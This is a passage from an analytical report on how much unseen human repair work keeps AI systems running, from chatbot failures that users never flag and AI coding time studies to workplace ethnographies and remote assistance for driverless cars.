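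That drop matters because 63% of the conversations contain only one message from the user, who therefore had no chance to object in the log. These conversations seem to account for most of the invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof argue that they do not. By their counts, about 13,200 failures drew at least some reaction. If those are half of the failures in longer conversations, the longer conversations also contain about 13,200 invisible failures. The full dataset has about 49,400 invisible failures, so nearly three-quarters must come from single-message conversations. The 79% therefore partly reflects how often users send only one message.

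The transcripts don't show whether users then fixed the answer, gave up or believed it, so they can't establish how many conversations led to an acceptable result. The share is about 37% if users repaired none of the invisible failures and about 87% if they repaired all of them, not counting the visible failures that users went on to fix.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into types, and a conversation can belong to several. The most common is the "walkaway", where the conversation stops with the user's goal unmet and no complaint. It is also the most ambiguous, because users may stop typing when they have a usable first draft or when they have given up.

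The next most common types are the "silent mismatch", a competent answer to a question the user did not ask, and the "confidence trap", where the chatbot presents something false as certain and the user accepts it. Here, "accepts" means only that the user did not challenge the claim in the chat, and some users may have checked it afterwards. Rarer types include the "death spiral", where the chatbot keeps giving nearly the same answer despite repeated corrections, and the "partial recovery", where someone spots a problem but fixes only part of it.

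AI models did this labelling too. They first tagged each turn of a conversation with any of 63 signals, such as the user correcting the AI or the AI sounding falsely confident. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of these tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of these decisions when they worked from the summaries and on 86% when they read the conversations.

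Agreement of this kind is weak evidence of accuracy, so the 63% is best treated as a rough figure. Both models worked from the same summaries, so a mistake in a summary would mislead both in the same way. The tags were also less reliable than the final labels. On whether the chatbot had made a factual error, the models' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Potts and Sudhof read conversations themselves while developing the categories, and found that checking a single one properly could take extensive research.

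The WildChat data is also old, because its chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test newer models, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-message conversations and collected new answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newer models. However, Opus 4.6 graded its own answers as well as those of the other models, and may have missed errors that it would make itself.

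Nearly all the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user ever saw the new answers. The test's results on the kinds of failure are more informative. Sonnet failed to ask for a needed clarification in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original answers, but it provided more than the user had asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. If this holds in real use, people may now spend less of their time fixing a chatbot's answers and more of it trimming them.

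### What repair costs in time

The best-known study that timed people working with AI is now mainly of historical interest because it tested tools from the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They had to describe each task before the coin flip, so they could not redefine it to suit the AI.

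The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

The programmers spent some of the extra time repairing the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of working time in the screen recordings that the researchers analysed, or about 11 minutes of a task that would take 119 minutes with AI and 100 without. The programmers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and less time writing code themselves, so repair alone does not account for the slowdown. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from people who knew very large projects unusually well, and say that newcomers to a project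 might well have gained time.

In August 2025, METR began an experiment to update the result with better tools and more people (METR, 2026). It recruited 57 programmers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 newcomers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

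METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This is the reverse of routing around, because it kept the tasks where AI helped most out of the comparison and made AI look less useful than it was. Some programmers also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while the agent ran.

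People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between felt and measured speed in the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may be better calibrated or overcorrecting. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts or people with a grievance.

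The most detailed figures for office work in general come from *The Work AI Index 2026*, for which Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. They did the survey for the research arm of Glean, which sells workplace AI software. The workers said they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable: 2.3 hours giving it background information, 2.2 supervising its output, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on other chores such as cleaning up and switching between tools.

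Only some of that is repair. Giving an AI background information is closer to ordinary use, and supervising it is checking, which leads to repair only when the worker finds a fault. Debugging and the other chores take 1.9 hours a week, or 4.1 with supervision included. The same workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Subtracting one figure from the other could count checking time twice, because some workers may already have allowed for it in their estimates.

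In the same survey, 12% of workers admitted to passing on AI output that they believed was wrong, which suggests that people do not always fix the errors they notice.

Glean has an interest in these results, because the report blames much of the extra work on AI tools that lack information about the company using them. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) uses a more representative sample, from a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults conducted with the pollster Ipsos. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% unchanged. They revised another 27% more extensively and mostly reworked or redid 5%.

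Respondents to Glean's survey said that 36% of their AI sessions failed and needed a restart or substantial rework. That is close to Epoch AI's 32% figure for everything beyond minor edits, but about seven times its figure for work that people mostly redid. Both surveys rely on people noticing and remembering their own corrections.

Workers told Epoch AI that about one in six of the tasks they did with AI now took longer than before. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time, so heavy editing does not clearly explain the longer times. One possible reason is that careful checking takes just as long when there is nothing to fix. Some people may also be doing more of a task, or doing it better, with AI's help.

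## What do workers do to keep AI running in hospitals, offices and waste plants?

Ethnographers spend months or years watching people work, so they can see repairs that nobody would think to mention in a survey. They have studied AI and similar automation in places such as an airport, a recycling plant, hospitals, a police force and a broadcaster. None of these studies gives a repair rate, but they describe what the staff did in enough detail to suggest what a performance report would have left out.

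### Work before and after the machine

In March 2020, an American airport introduced four floor-cleaning robots with ultraviolet lamps for disinfection. The manufacturer supplied them free in return for being able to test new software and add-ons across more than half a million square feet of busy floor. *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) describes 20 months of observation and interviews there. The airport had sent most of its 79 cleaners home at the start of the pandemic and had not yet brought all of them back. Those at work had each taken on two or three extra tasks, partly to cover for absent colleagues and partly because of the robots. They complained of having to guess where the robots were and how they were doing. One said that this added ten minutes to their routine, about 2% of an eight-hour shift, or 8% if the cleaner meant ten minutes in each of the shift's four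 rounds.

*AI and Essential Labor* (Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021), apparently describing the same airport, reports that one employee's job was to follow the robots all day, restart them when they stalled and mop up the water they left behind. A maintenance supervisor blamed the water partly on the software, saying it made the robots turn more often than seemed necessary, which loosened the squeegee and left wet patches where people could slip.

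The robots also record every move they make, and Spektor and colleagues point out that an airport could use this data to prove that it had cleaned every corner. Such a report would show how much floor the robots had covered but would leave out the mopping done by the employee.

The same research group studied a recycling plant in the American South, where people work before and after the sorting machines. According to UT Austin, where some of the researchers worked, sorters first pull out items that can't be recycled, because these can jam the machines and stop the whole plant. Further along, other workers remove what the machines miss. The general manager told Spektor and colleagues that a stream of paper might be only 90% paper after going through the system, so people had to pick out bags and flattened containers.

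Workers at the start of the line work around the machines' limitations, and workers at the end correct their mistakes. If the plant reported only the purity of the paper it sold, the machines would get credit for what both groups of workers do.

The plant also ran an average of one extra day a month to make up for time lost to machine problems. If it normally runs about 22 days a month, that is 4% to 5% more working time. But the extra day made up for all kinds of mechanical trouble, some of which even a perfect AI would not prevent.

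In *Patchwork*, Fox, Shorey and colleagues (2023) give that name to the human labour that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it actually does. They developed the idea from observation and interviews at two American sites, where frontline workers continually calibrated, troubleshot and repaired the technology. The size of the gap depends on what the seller promised. The gap is smaller for a robot sold as a cleaning machine that needs an attendant than for the same robot sold as a replacement for a cleaner.

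Publicity can make the gap harder to see. Spektor and colleagues collected five years of American news photographs about automation in airport cleaning and recycling. The photographs tended to show either the workers or the machines, rarely both.

Shops and farms need this kind of work too. In *AI in Context*, Mateescu and Elish describe shop staff guiding confused customers through self-checkout and stepping in when the equipment fails. They also found that farmers had to put resources into making their crop data machine-readable to get the full benefit of AI. A supermarket that counted every self-checkout sale as a sale without a cashier would miss the help its staff gave.

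How workers prepare the input can determine whether an AI gives an answer. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of eleven clinics in Thailand, based on interviews and observation. Nurses there photographed the backs of patients' eyes, and Google's system checked the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low.

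Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs until the system accepted them, because a rejection could mean sending the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the picture was readable. Rejecting poor photographs is still sensible, since a wrong all-clear could lead to a patient losing their sight.

An accuracy figure that covered only the accepted photographs would leave out both the rejections and the nurses' extra work. If, for example, the system had given a correct answer for 95% of the photographs it accepted, it would have done so for only 75% of those the nurses submitted.

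### Getting people to act on the output

A correct output is useless if nobody acts on it. Duke University's health system introduced Sepsis Watch, an AI tool that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, and Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published a study of the rollout in 2020. In Brown's *The hidden work created by artificial intelligence programs*, an article about a conference where Elish spoke, she explains that the tool disrupted how nurses and doctors usually communicated. The developers had not anticipated that rapid response nurses would have to work out how best to pass the risk scores on to doctors and how to fit the tool into the emergency department's existing routines.

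Elish calls this repair work. It fits this report's definition of repair, because a warning that never reaches a doctor is unusable. But the nurses were not correcting the scores, which may already have been right, so their work would not raise the model's measured accuracy. It could even lower that accuracy by making correct warnings look false.

Elish said at a conference that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved the care of patients with sepsis. That is not a trial result, but any improvement came from both the nurses' work and the software. Another hospital that bought the software because of Duke's results might see less improvement if it didn't assign anyone to contact doctors.

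Staff at a public healthcare organisation in Finland did similar work for a robot that only sent emails. In *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, Alastalo and Lehto (2025) observed more than 70 weekly meetings of a data team of about ten people. They did 15 interviews, including some with managers and with "main users", the employees who help their colleagues use the patient record system.

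Doctors and nurses often left required details, such as the reason for a visit, out of patients' records, and the organisation's state funding depended partly on this data. Every Sunday, the robot emailed those responsible a count of their faulty entries and a request to fix them. The robot followed fixed rules and used no AI, so the study is better evidence about office automation in general than about AI.

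Most of the robot's breakdowns happened soon after it was introduced. When it broke down, the team joked that it was on vacation and sent the emails themselves. They got no alert when it stopped, and once, while their foreperson was on holiday, nobody noticed for weeks.

Helping the robot when it was running normally took more work than dealing with its breakdowns. An outside company supplied the robot, and the organisation interpreted data protection law as barring it from handling patients' data, so the emails could not link to the faulty entries. Recipients who couldn't find their errors asked the main users. One main user described the job as being the "robot's robot".

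Many errors stayed in the records because staff did not act on the emails. According to one main user, a senior doctor refused to correct any errors, saying that someone else would do it or they would remain. The data team's foreperson eventually wrote a sterner letter on the robot's behalf, with approval from two top managers. Some main users had expected the emails to fail and kept sending their own lists of errors every month.

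Alastalo and Lehto call these persistent obstacles "friction", to distinguish them from breakdowns. A log of breakdowns would show that the robot had become more reliable, and a count of emails would also look good. But the number of errors in the records, which the robot was meant to reduce, had not fallen significantly. A more capable AI might have written clearer emails, though the team had already tried rewording them, with little effect. The AI would still have needed permission to see patients' data and some authority over doctors.

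People who pass on an AI's output can also change it. In a 2022 article, Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva describe 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, who were using a learning algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers had to explain its predictions to police managers. At first they just passed the predictions on. Later they interpreted them, and eventually they selected among them and substituted their own judgement. The officers could not see how the algorithm reached its predictions, and the managers relied on the officers.

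If burglaries fell where the police had patrolled, the algorithm might get credit in a report for choices the officers had made. But it isn't clear that the officers were repairing anything. An algorithm can be right for reasons an officer can't see, so some of the officers' changes may have made the choices worse. Crime figures may not show which choices were better, because patrols can change where crime happens or gets recorded.

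### What managers see

The Finnish robot looked better to people higher up the organisation. Data workers told Alastalo and Lehto that senior managers did not know how it worked in practice, and the managers also judged it by a different standard. In an interview, the data team's foreperson said the robot had met expectations "quite nicely" because it had drawn attention to careful record-keeping. At a team meeting in June 2024, the foreperson (possibly a different person, since the post changed hands a few times) called it useless and a burden.

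Both descriptions may be fair. A robot that got people talking about record-keeping had some value, even if it did not reduce the errors. But the managers overlooked the extra work it caused. Team members suggested scrapping it to save money, but the organisation kept it because it had already paid for it.

At RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, managers organised the repairs themselves. Carillon (2025), in *Closing the Algorithmic Black Box*, describes working for 13 months as an assistant to the head of data management, whose department was building a system to recommend articles on RTBF's news website. The system broke down four times. Two breakdowns were technical faults that staff fixed within days. A missed software update caused one, and the accidental deletion of some code caused the other.

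The other two took months to fix. In one, the system kept recommending old news, including the launch of the government's COVID-19 app long after the pandemic had subsided. Staff hand-labelled a sample of articles by how long each would stay relevant, from 24 hours to indefinitely, and used the labels to train another algorithm.

The other began when RTBF published articles about a journalist's suicide at its headquarters. Alongside them, the system recommended only articles about employee well-being and workplace abuse, which seemed to imply that RTBF was to blame. Managers switched the system off. Over the next two months, editors helped write rules for sensitive subjects, and engineers began building a way for them to exclude individual articles from recommendations.

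Carillon calls these repairs "patching", meaning fixing the visible problem without changing a system's basic design or authority. Project managers blamed both longer breakdowns largely on the editorial teams' lack of involvement. Some editors opposed the system, while others lacked the time or did not feel entitled to take part. The managers hoped that working together on repairs would win the editors over, but technical and other support staff did most of the labelling. Resistance faded with each repair, and by the end of the fieldwork people rarely discussed the system.

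Whether the patches left the root cause alone depends on what that cause was. The labels did address the reason the system recommended old news, and because they changed the system, that work was closer to building than to repair. But the patches did not settle whether software should choose news at all. Carillon got most of the data from the project's supporters, so the editors' side of that argument is less clear.

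The "do not recommend" mark is more like ongoing repair, because an editor has to apply it to each new article that might cause trouble. If RTBF went a year without an embarrassing recommendation, the editors would deserve some of the credit, but a report on the recommender's performance might well give all of it to the software.

### Overrated AI and underrated workers

When staff keep a system working and nobody records their effort, managers may overrate the system and underrate the staff. In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue that these two misjudgements reinforce each other. They reviewed research on AI in American child welfare, home healthcare and school teaching, and drew on more than ten years of their own work with people in these jobs. Most of these workers are women, and society has long undervalued their skills.

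The loop can start when managers or developers think a job is simpler than it is. They build a tool without consulting the workers, so it fits the job badly. They then test it in ways that favour the tool and require the workers to use it. When it disappoints, they blame the workers and see even less reason to draw on their expertise for the next tool.

In child welfare, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives a family a risk score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which reports of possible mistreatment to pursue. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, but the staff's training and the law require them to judge immediate danger. Managers nevertheless compared how well the staff and the tool predicted removals, and used the comparison to justify introducing the tool.

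The developers asked for the staff's views only after building the model. One worker said that when staff reported doubts about a score, they tended to get back an explanation of why it was right. Staff could override scores, but feared for their jobs if they did so too often.

In schools, tutoring software let each pupil work at their own pace, but teachers needed to keep the class roughly together for discussion. Some teachers struggled with this conflict and eventually stopped using the software. Kawakami and colleagues quote the education researcher Neil Selwyn's observation that people tend to blame limited use of technology in schools on teachers' age, lack of interest or incompetence.

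The home healthcare case is weaker because it is mostly about tools that nobody has built. A 2022 review found only nine studies of technology to support home health aides, and in seven of them aides were just one of several possible user groups. This suggests that developers overlook aides, but it doesn't show that failing tools damage aides' reputations. Care robots are a better example. A review of 27 papers found that the robots seldom saved time, because carers had to operate and maintain them.

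The three cases provide much stronger evidence that undervaluing workers leads to bad tools than that bad tools lead people to value workers less. Establishing the second claim would require comparing managers' opinions of their staff before and after a tool failed, which Kawakami and colleagues don't present.

Doctors don't fit the first half of the loop well either. Kawakami and colleagues say that most medical AI has also failed to help doctors, and that the developers of early tools did not consult them either. So a tool can fail even when its users have high status. The difference, they argue, is that doctors could then ignore the tools, which gave developers a reason to find out what doctors wanted.

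The Belgian and Finnish studies are consistent with this argument. RTBF's editors kept their distance from the recommender and ended up with a say in its rules. The Finnish data team, which had much less power, unsuccessfully suggested scrapping its robot. But these are only two workplaces, and they differed in many other ways.

The loop can also break. Kawakami and colleagues say research on the Allegheny tool helped lead some American states to stop using similar ones. In *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, a summary of the research, Kawakami (2026) warns that hype around AI and its growing capabilities may make people underestimate workers even more. This is plausible, since a more capable system makes it easier to believe that staff contribute little. But that belief would also be closer to the truth if the system needed less help. The three cases can't show which effect is stronger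 because they mostly involve older kinds of AI.

### Adaptation or concealed failure?

A sceptic could reply that people have to adapt to any new technology. Office workers with a new photocopier learn which tray jams, and they don't conclude that the photocopier doesn't work. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* (Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, 2025), the introduction to the journal issue containing the Finnish and Belgian studies, describes a school of thought in which things are always falling apart and the world moves forward through constant repair. It also notes that companies often release half-finished software and improve it as faults are found.

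The sceptic is right that the presence of human work alone proves little. That work hides a failure only if the system needs it to keep doing what people credit the system with, and the people relying on the results don't know this.

Tracking the work over time can help show whether it has to continue. Adaptation should take less effort as staff learn and engineers fix the recurring faults. If the airport cleaner's ten minutes had fallen to two a year later, most of the original ten would have been adaptation, but if the cleaner still spent ten, that time would be part of the regular work of running the robots. The Finnish robot broke down less after its first months, but the confusion about its emails persisted because they still contained no links.

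Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), an essay on AI and labour, disputes the common claim that this kind of work is temporary. Its examples include people who catch mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits. Developers use what these people know to improve the AI. If the AI does improve, the same mistakes should become rarer. An office could check this by counting them in similar documents in January and December. If the number had not fallen, that would be a good reason to doubt that the work is temporary.

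An AI tool can also need human work indefinitely without being a failure. Someone may always have to make sure that doctors act on Sepsis Watch's warnings, but the tool is still useful to a hospital that gives nurses time for this. The recycling plant's managers know about the extra day a month because they have to schedule it, but a manager at another plant who sees only the machines' advertised speed would not.

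The ethnographies cover so few workplaces that it is hard to say how common concealed failure is. The papers on American waste work seem to describe only one airport and one recycling plant in total. Most of the systems studied also predate today's chatbots and agents. Researchers may find more to write about in troubled projects, though such projects are not rare. Alastalo and Lehto cite an estimate that 30% to 50% of office-robot projects fail.

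Companies sometimes recognise a machine's limits despite the hidden work that keeps it running. In an analysis published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Haldankar and a co-author report that recycling companies are moving away from sorting robots and towards using AI alone to monitor waste. They attribute the shift to problems with the robots' speed, reliability and grip. Some of the repair work in recycling plants may therefore be poor evidence of the AI's ability. For example, a worker who picks a bottle off the belt may be making up for a weak gripper, even though the AI recognised the bottle correctly.

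## How often do people help driverless cars?

In 2026, a US senator asked seven driverless car companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to answer. They should know, because they log this help. Other employers seldom record such repairs, so ethnographers have to watch them happen.

This help is usually called remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere guide an automated vehicle that is stuck or uncertain. It counts as repair only if the car would otherwise have stayed stuck or made a mistake.

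### From request to advice

The seven companies described their systems in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. Most of them share the principle that the human assistant gives information or advice and the vehicle's software does the driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) sets out this principle for Aurora's driverless trucks.

Motional, which develops robotaxis, gives the example of a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point. The car stops and sends a request to the company's centre in Las Vegas, with details of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. The software then checks the surroundings again and makes the manoeuvre only if it appears safe. If advice can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send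 someone to it.

At Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, a request for help goes to any free agent who has passed the training for that type of question. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car's software keeps making its own decisions while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, the software usually resolves the question before an answer arrives. It can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one of the company's videos, a car lets a cyclist pass before taking the route an agent suggested. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean.

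*Express Terms* (2026), a draft of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, separately defines two other jobs that are easy to confuse with this one. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time from somewhere else, much as hidden operators control robots in some demonstrations. A test driver, often called a safety driver, sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the software throughout the trip, and can take over immediately.

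Some companies' assistants can do a little remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla's can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that makes a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to get it out of a lane on a fast road, but said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the word "advice" understates what assistants do. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that telling a car the colour of a traffic light is part of driving it, even if the person never touches the controls. The dispute is partly about legal responsibility, since drivers need licences and can be liable for crashes. When measuring how much the car depends on people, the assistant's job title matters less than whether their answer changed what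 the car did.

### What Markey asked and what the companies answered

Markey (2026) sent the companies 14 questions on 3 February. One was how many assistance sessions took place per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them changed the vehicle's driving plan. Together, those two figures would give an approximate intervention rate.

No company gave either figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report on the investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo said the data were trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. May Mobility said that its rate was constantly changing and that companies did not measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead.

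May Mobility has a point about comparing request rates between companies. Its cars request approval for manoeuvres outside their normal driving behaviour, so they might send more requests than cars that wait until they are stuck, even if they drive just as well. But a company could still publish its own rate each year, with a definition, so that outsiders could see whether it was falling.

Two companies offered evidence of improvement. Waymo said that its requests per mile had fallen "materially", without giving a number. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These percentages show a change in the mix of interactions, but not how much the total changed. If there were 100 interactions per thousand miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles, the total would now be about 11 if the other 10 had stayed the same,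 or 1,500 if the 90 had. Motional says its cars have got better at avoiding obstacles, so the truth is probably much nearer the first case.

The companies were more forthcoming about how they organise the work:

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
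| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and have Philippine driving licences. Markey's office treats this, and the extra tenth of a second of delay it adds, as safety risks. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The extra delay is small compared with the seconds an assistant takes to look at the scene and reply. Traffic can change in those seconds wherever the assistant sits, so it matters whether the car checks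 the advice before acting on it.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, according to the letters and its *Advice, not control* (2026). They support a fleet of some 3,000 cars that drive more than four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week. News reports such as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) compare the 70 assistants with the 3,000 cars, which gives one assistant for about every 43 cars.

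Waymo has too few assistants for people to be secretly driving its cars. With 70 people on duty at any time, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 106 seconds per ride. If the cars average 20 mph (an assumption, since Waymo gives no speed), they drive for about 200,000 hours a week. Assistants who each handle one car at a time could then attend to the cars for at most 6% of their driving time. The real share must be lower, because assistants also wait for requests, and the 70 include a team that deals with crashes, police and towing.

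But 106 seconds per ride is still enough time for a lot of help. If each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time and assistants are busy half the time, they handle about 700,000 requests a week, or nearly two per ride. If they are busy 5% of the time, they handle about 70,000, or one for every six rides. Waymo's figures are compatible with both. A company has to employ enough people for its busiest moments, so its assistants may well spend much of a quiet night waiting.

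Waymo argues that the number of requests is not a good guide to its software's performance, because the cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed and settle the vast majority before an assistant answers. That is a good reason not to count every request as a failure. But Waymo also withheld the other figure Markey asked for, the share of sessions in which a person changed the car's plan, and this argument doesn't explain why.

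### What regulators count

For years, the nearest thing to a public record of human help was the "disengagement" report, which California required from companies testing automated vehicles. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as turning off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required a person to take over. Remote advice normally leaves that mode on, so a car could receive advice on every trip and the company could still report no disengagements. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2024) explains that the reports also covered only testing, not a company's ordinary commercial service.

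Even within those limits, companies did not all count the same things. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the number "a messy statistic" for this reason. That year, Waymo reported that its cars drove 11,000 miles between disengagements, up from 5,600.

A footnote in Markey's letter shows how far apart two accounts of human help can be. In 2021, Reuters reported that an anonymous former Waymo remote operator had needed to "disengage" the driving system and intervene around 30 times a day. That is more in one day than the 21 disengagements Waymo had publicly reported for the whole of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles.

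Nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy, and Markey calls the reason unclear. The operator may have used "disengage" loosely to describe help that the rule did not cover, or may have worked with cars outside California's testing programme. Waymo may also have left out events it should have reported. One anonymous account is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

California has dropped disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included every time the autonomous mode was switched off, even routinely or as a precaution. The old rule defined disengagement more narrowly than that, so the department and the companies may not have agreed on what the numbers meant. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says companies had complained that the reports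 could be burdensome and obscure serious events among trivial ones. Under the new rules, companies report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably.

The state adopted those rules on 28 April 2026. They set licensing and training standards for remote assistants. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists new measurements of system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, but none of how often remote assistance is used. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which did not change.

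Federal rules have moved more slowly. In January 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill that would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Stoppages would be an indirect measure of how often cars need help, since they would include cars that got stuck but not cars that an assistant helped in time. In March, Markey's office said he was preparing another bill, on remote assistance, with "robust reporting requirements". By July, the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). None of the seven companies seems to have published its intervention rate in the meantime.

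### When the assistant is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so the law required traffic to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

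This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Five other vehicles, apparently driven by people, also passed the bus.

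If the car would have kept waiting without an answer, the assistant spoiled a right result rather than repairing a wrong one. But the car might also have driven on by itself. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) recounts that Waymo had recalled its cars for a software update a month earlier, after officials in Texas reported at least 19 cases that school year of its cars illegally passing a school bus. So the software could make the same mistake, and it would be unfair to blame the assistants for the whole problem.

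The case is awkward for the companies because all seven had assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. That assurance is easier to believe when the software can check the advice. For example, a car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist on it. But when the car sends a question because its software can't tell whether a bus has its signals on, the software has little to check the answer against.

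Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The licence question matters less because the assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and even someone who has held a US licence for decades can misread a picture of a bus in a few seconds.

The rate at which assistants make mistakes like this is as uncertain as the rate at which they help. Markey asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to, and only Motional said directly that there were none. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. Some cases become public through crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed one that was formally a "remote operator collision". But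 a wrong answer that leads to no crash, like the one in Austin, would normally stay in the company's own logs.

### Do crash rates settle the matter?

Waymo prefers to be judged by its safety record. It says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. A pedestrian has no reason to care whether software or an assistant in Arizona prevented an accident. Even Koopman, a critic of Waymo, says the question is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe.

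The crash rate measures assisted performance, which seems right for deciding whether to allow these cars on the road, because the public encounters the cars with their assistants. Much of the safety record is probably due to the software anyway. Waymo says assistants play no part in split-second braking or swerving, and people answering questions over a network could hardly react in time. Without assistants, the most obvious change might be more cars stuck at the roadside rather than more collisions.

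In a letter urging NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, Senator Markey (2026) calls it an important redundancy, but he objects that companies advertise their cars as fully autonomous while refusing to say how often people help them. Crash rates can't show how often cars need help, because a car that needs it on every trip could be as safe as one that needs it once a month, as long as someone always answers.

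If Waymo had ten times as many cars and they needed help as often as now, it would need about 700 assistants on duty to respond as quickly. If the need for help per mile fell by 90%, 70 would still be enough. Waymo expects its rate to keep falling, but an investor or city planner would need the actual numbers to judge how fast.

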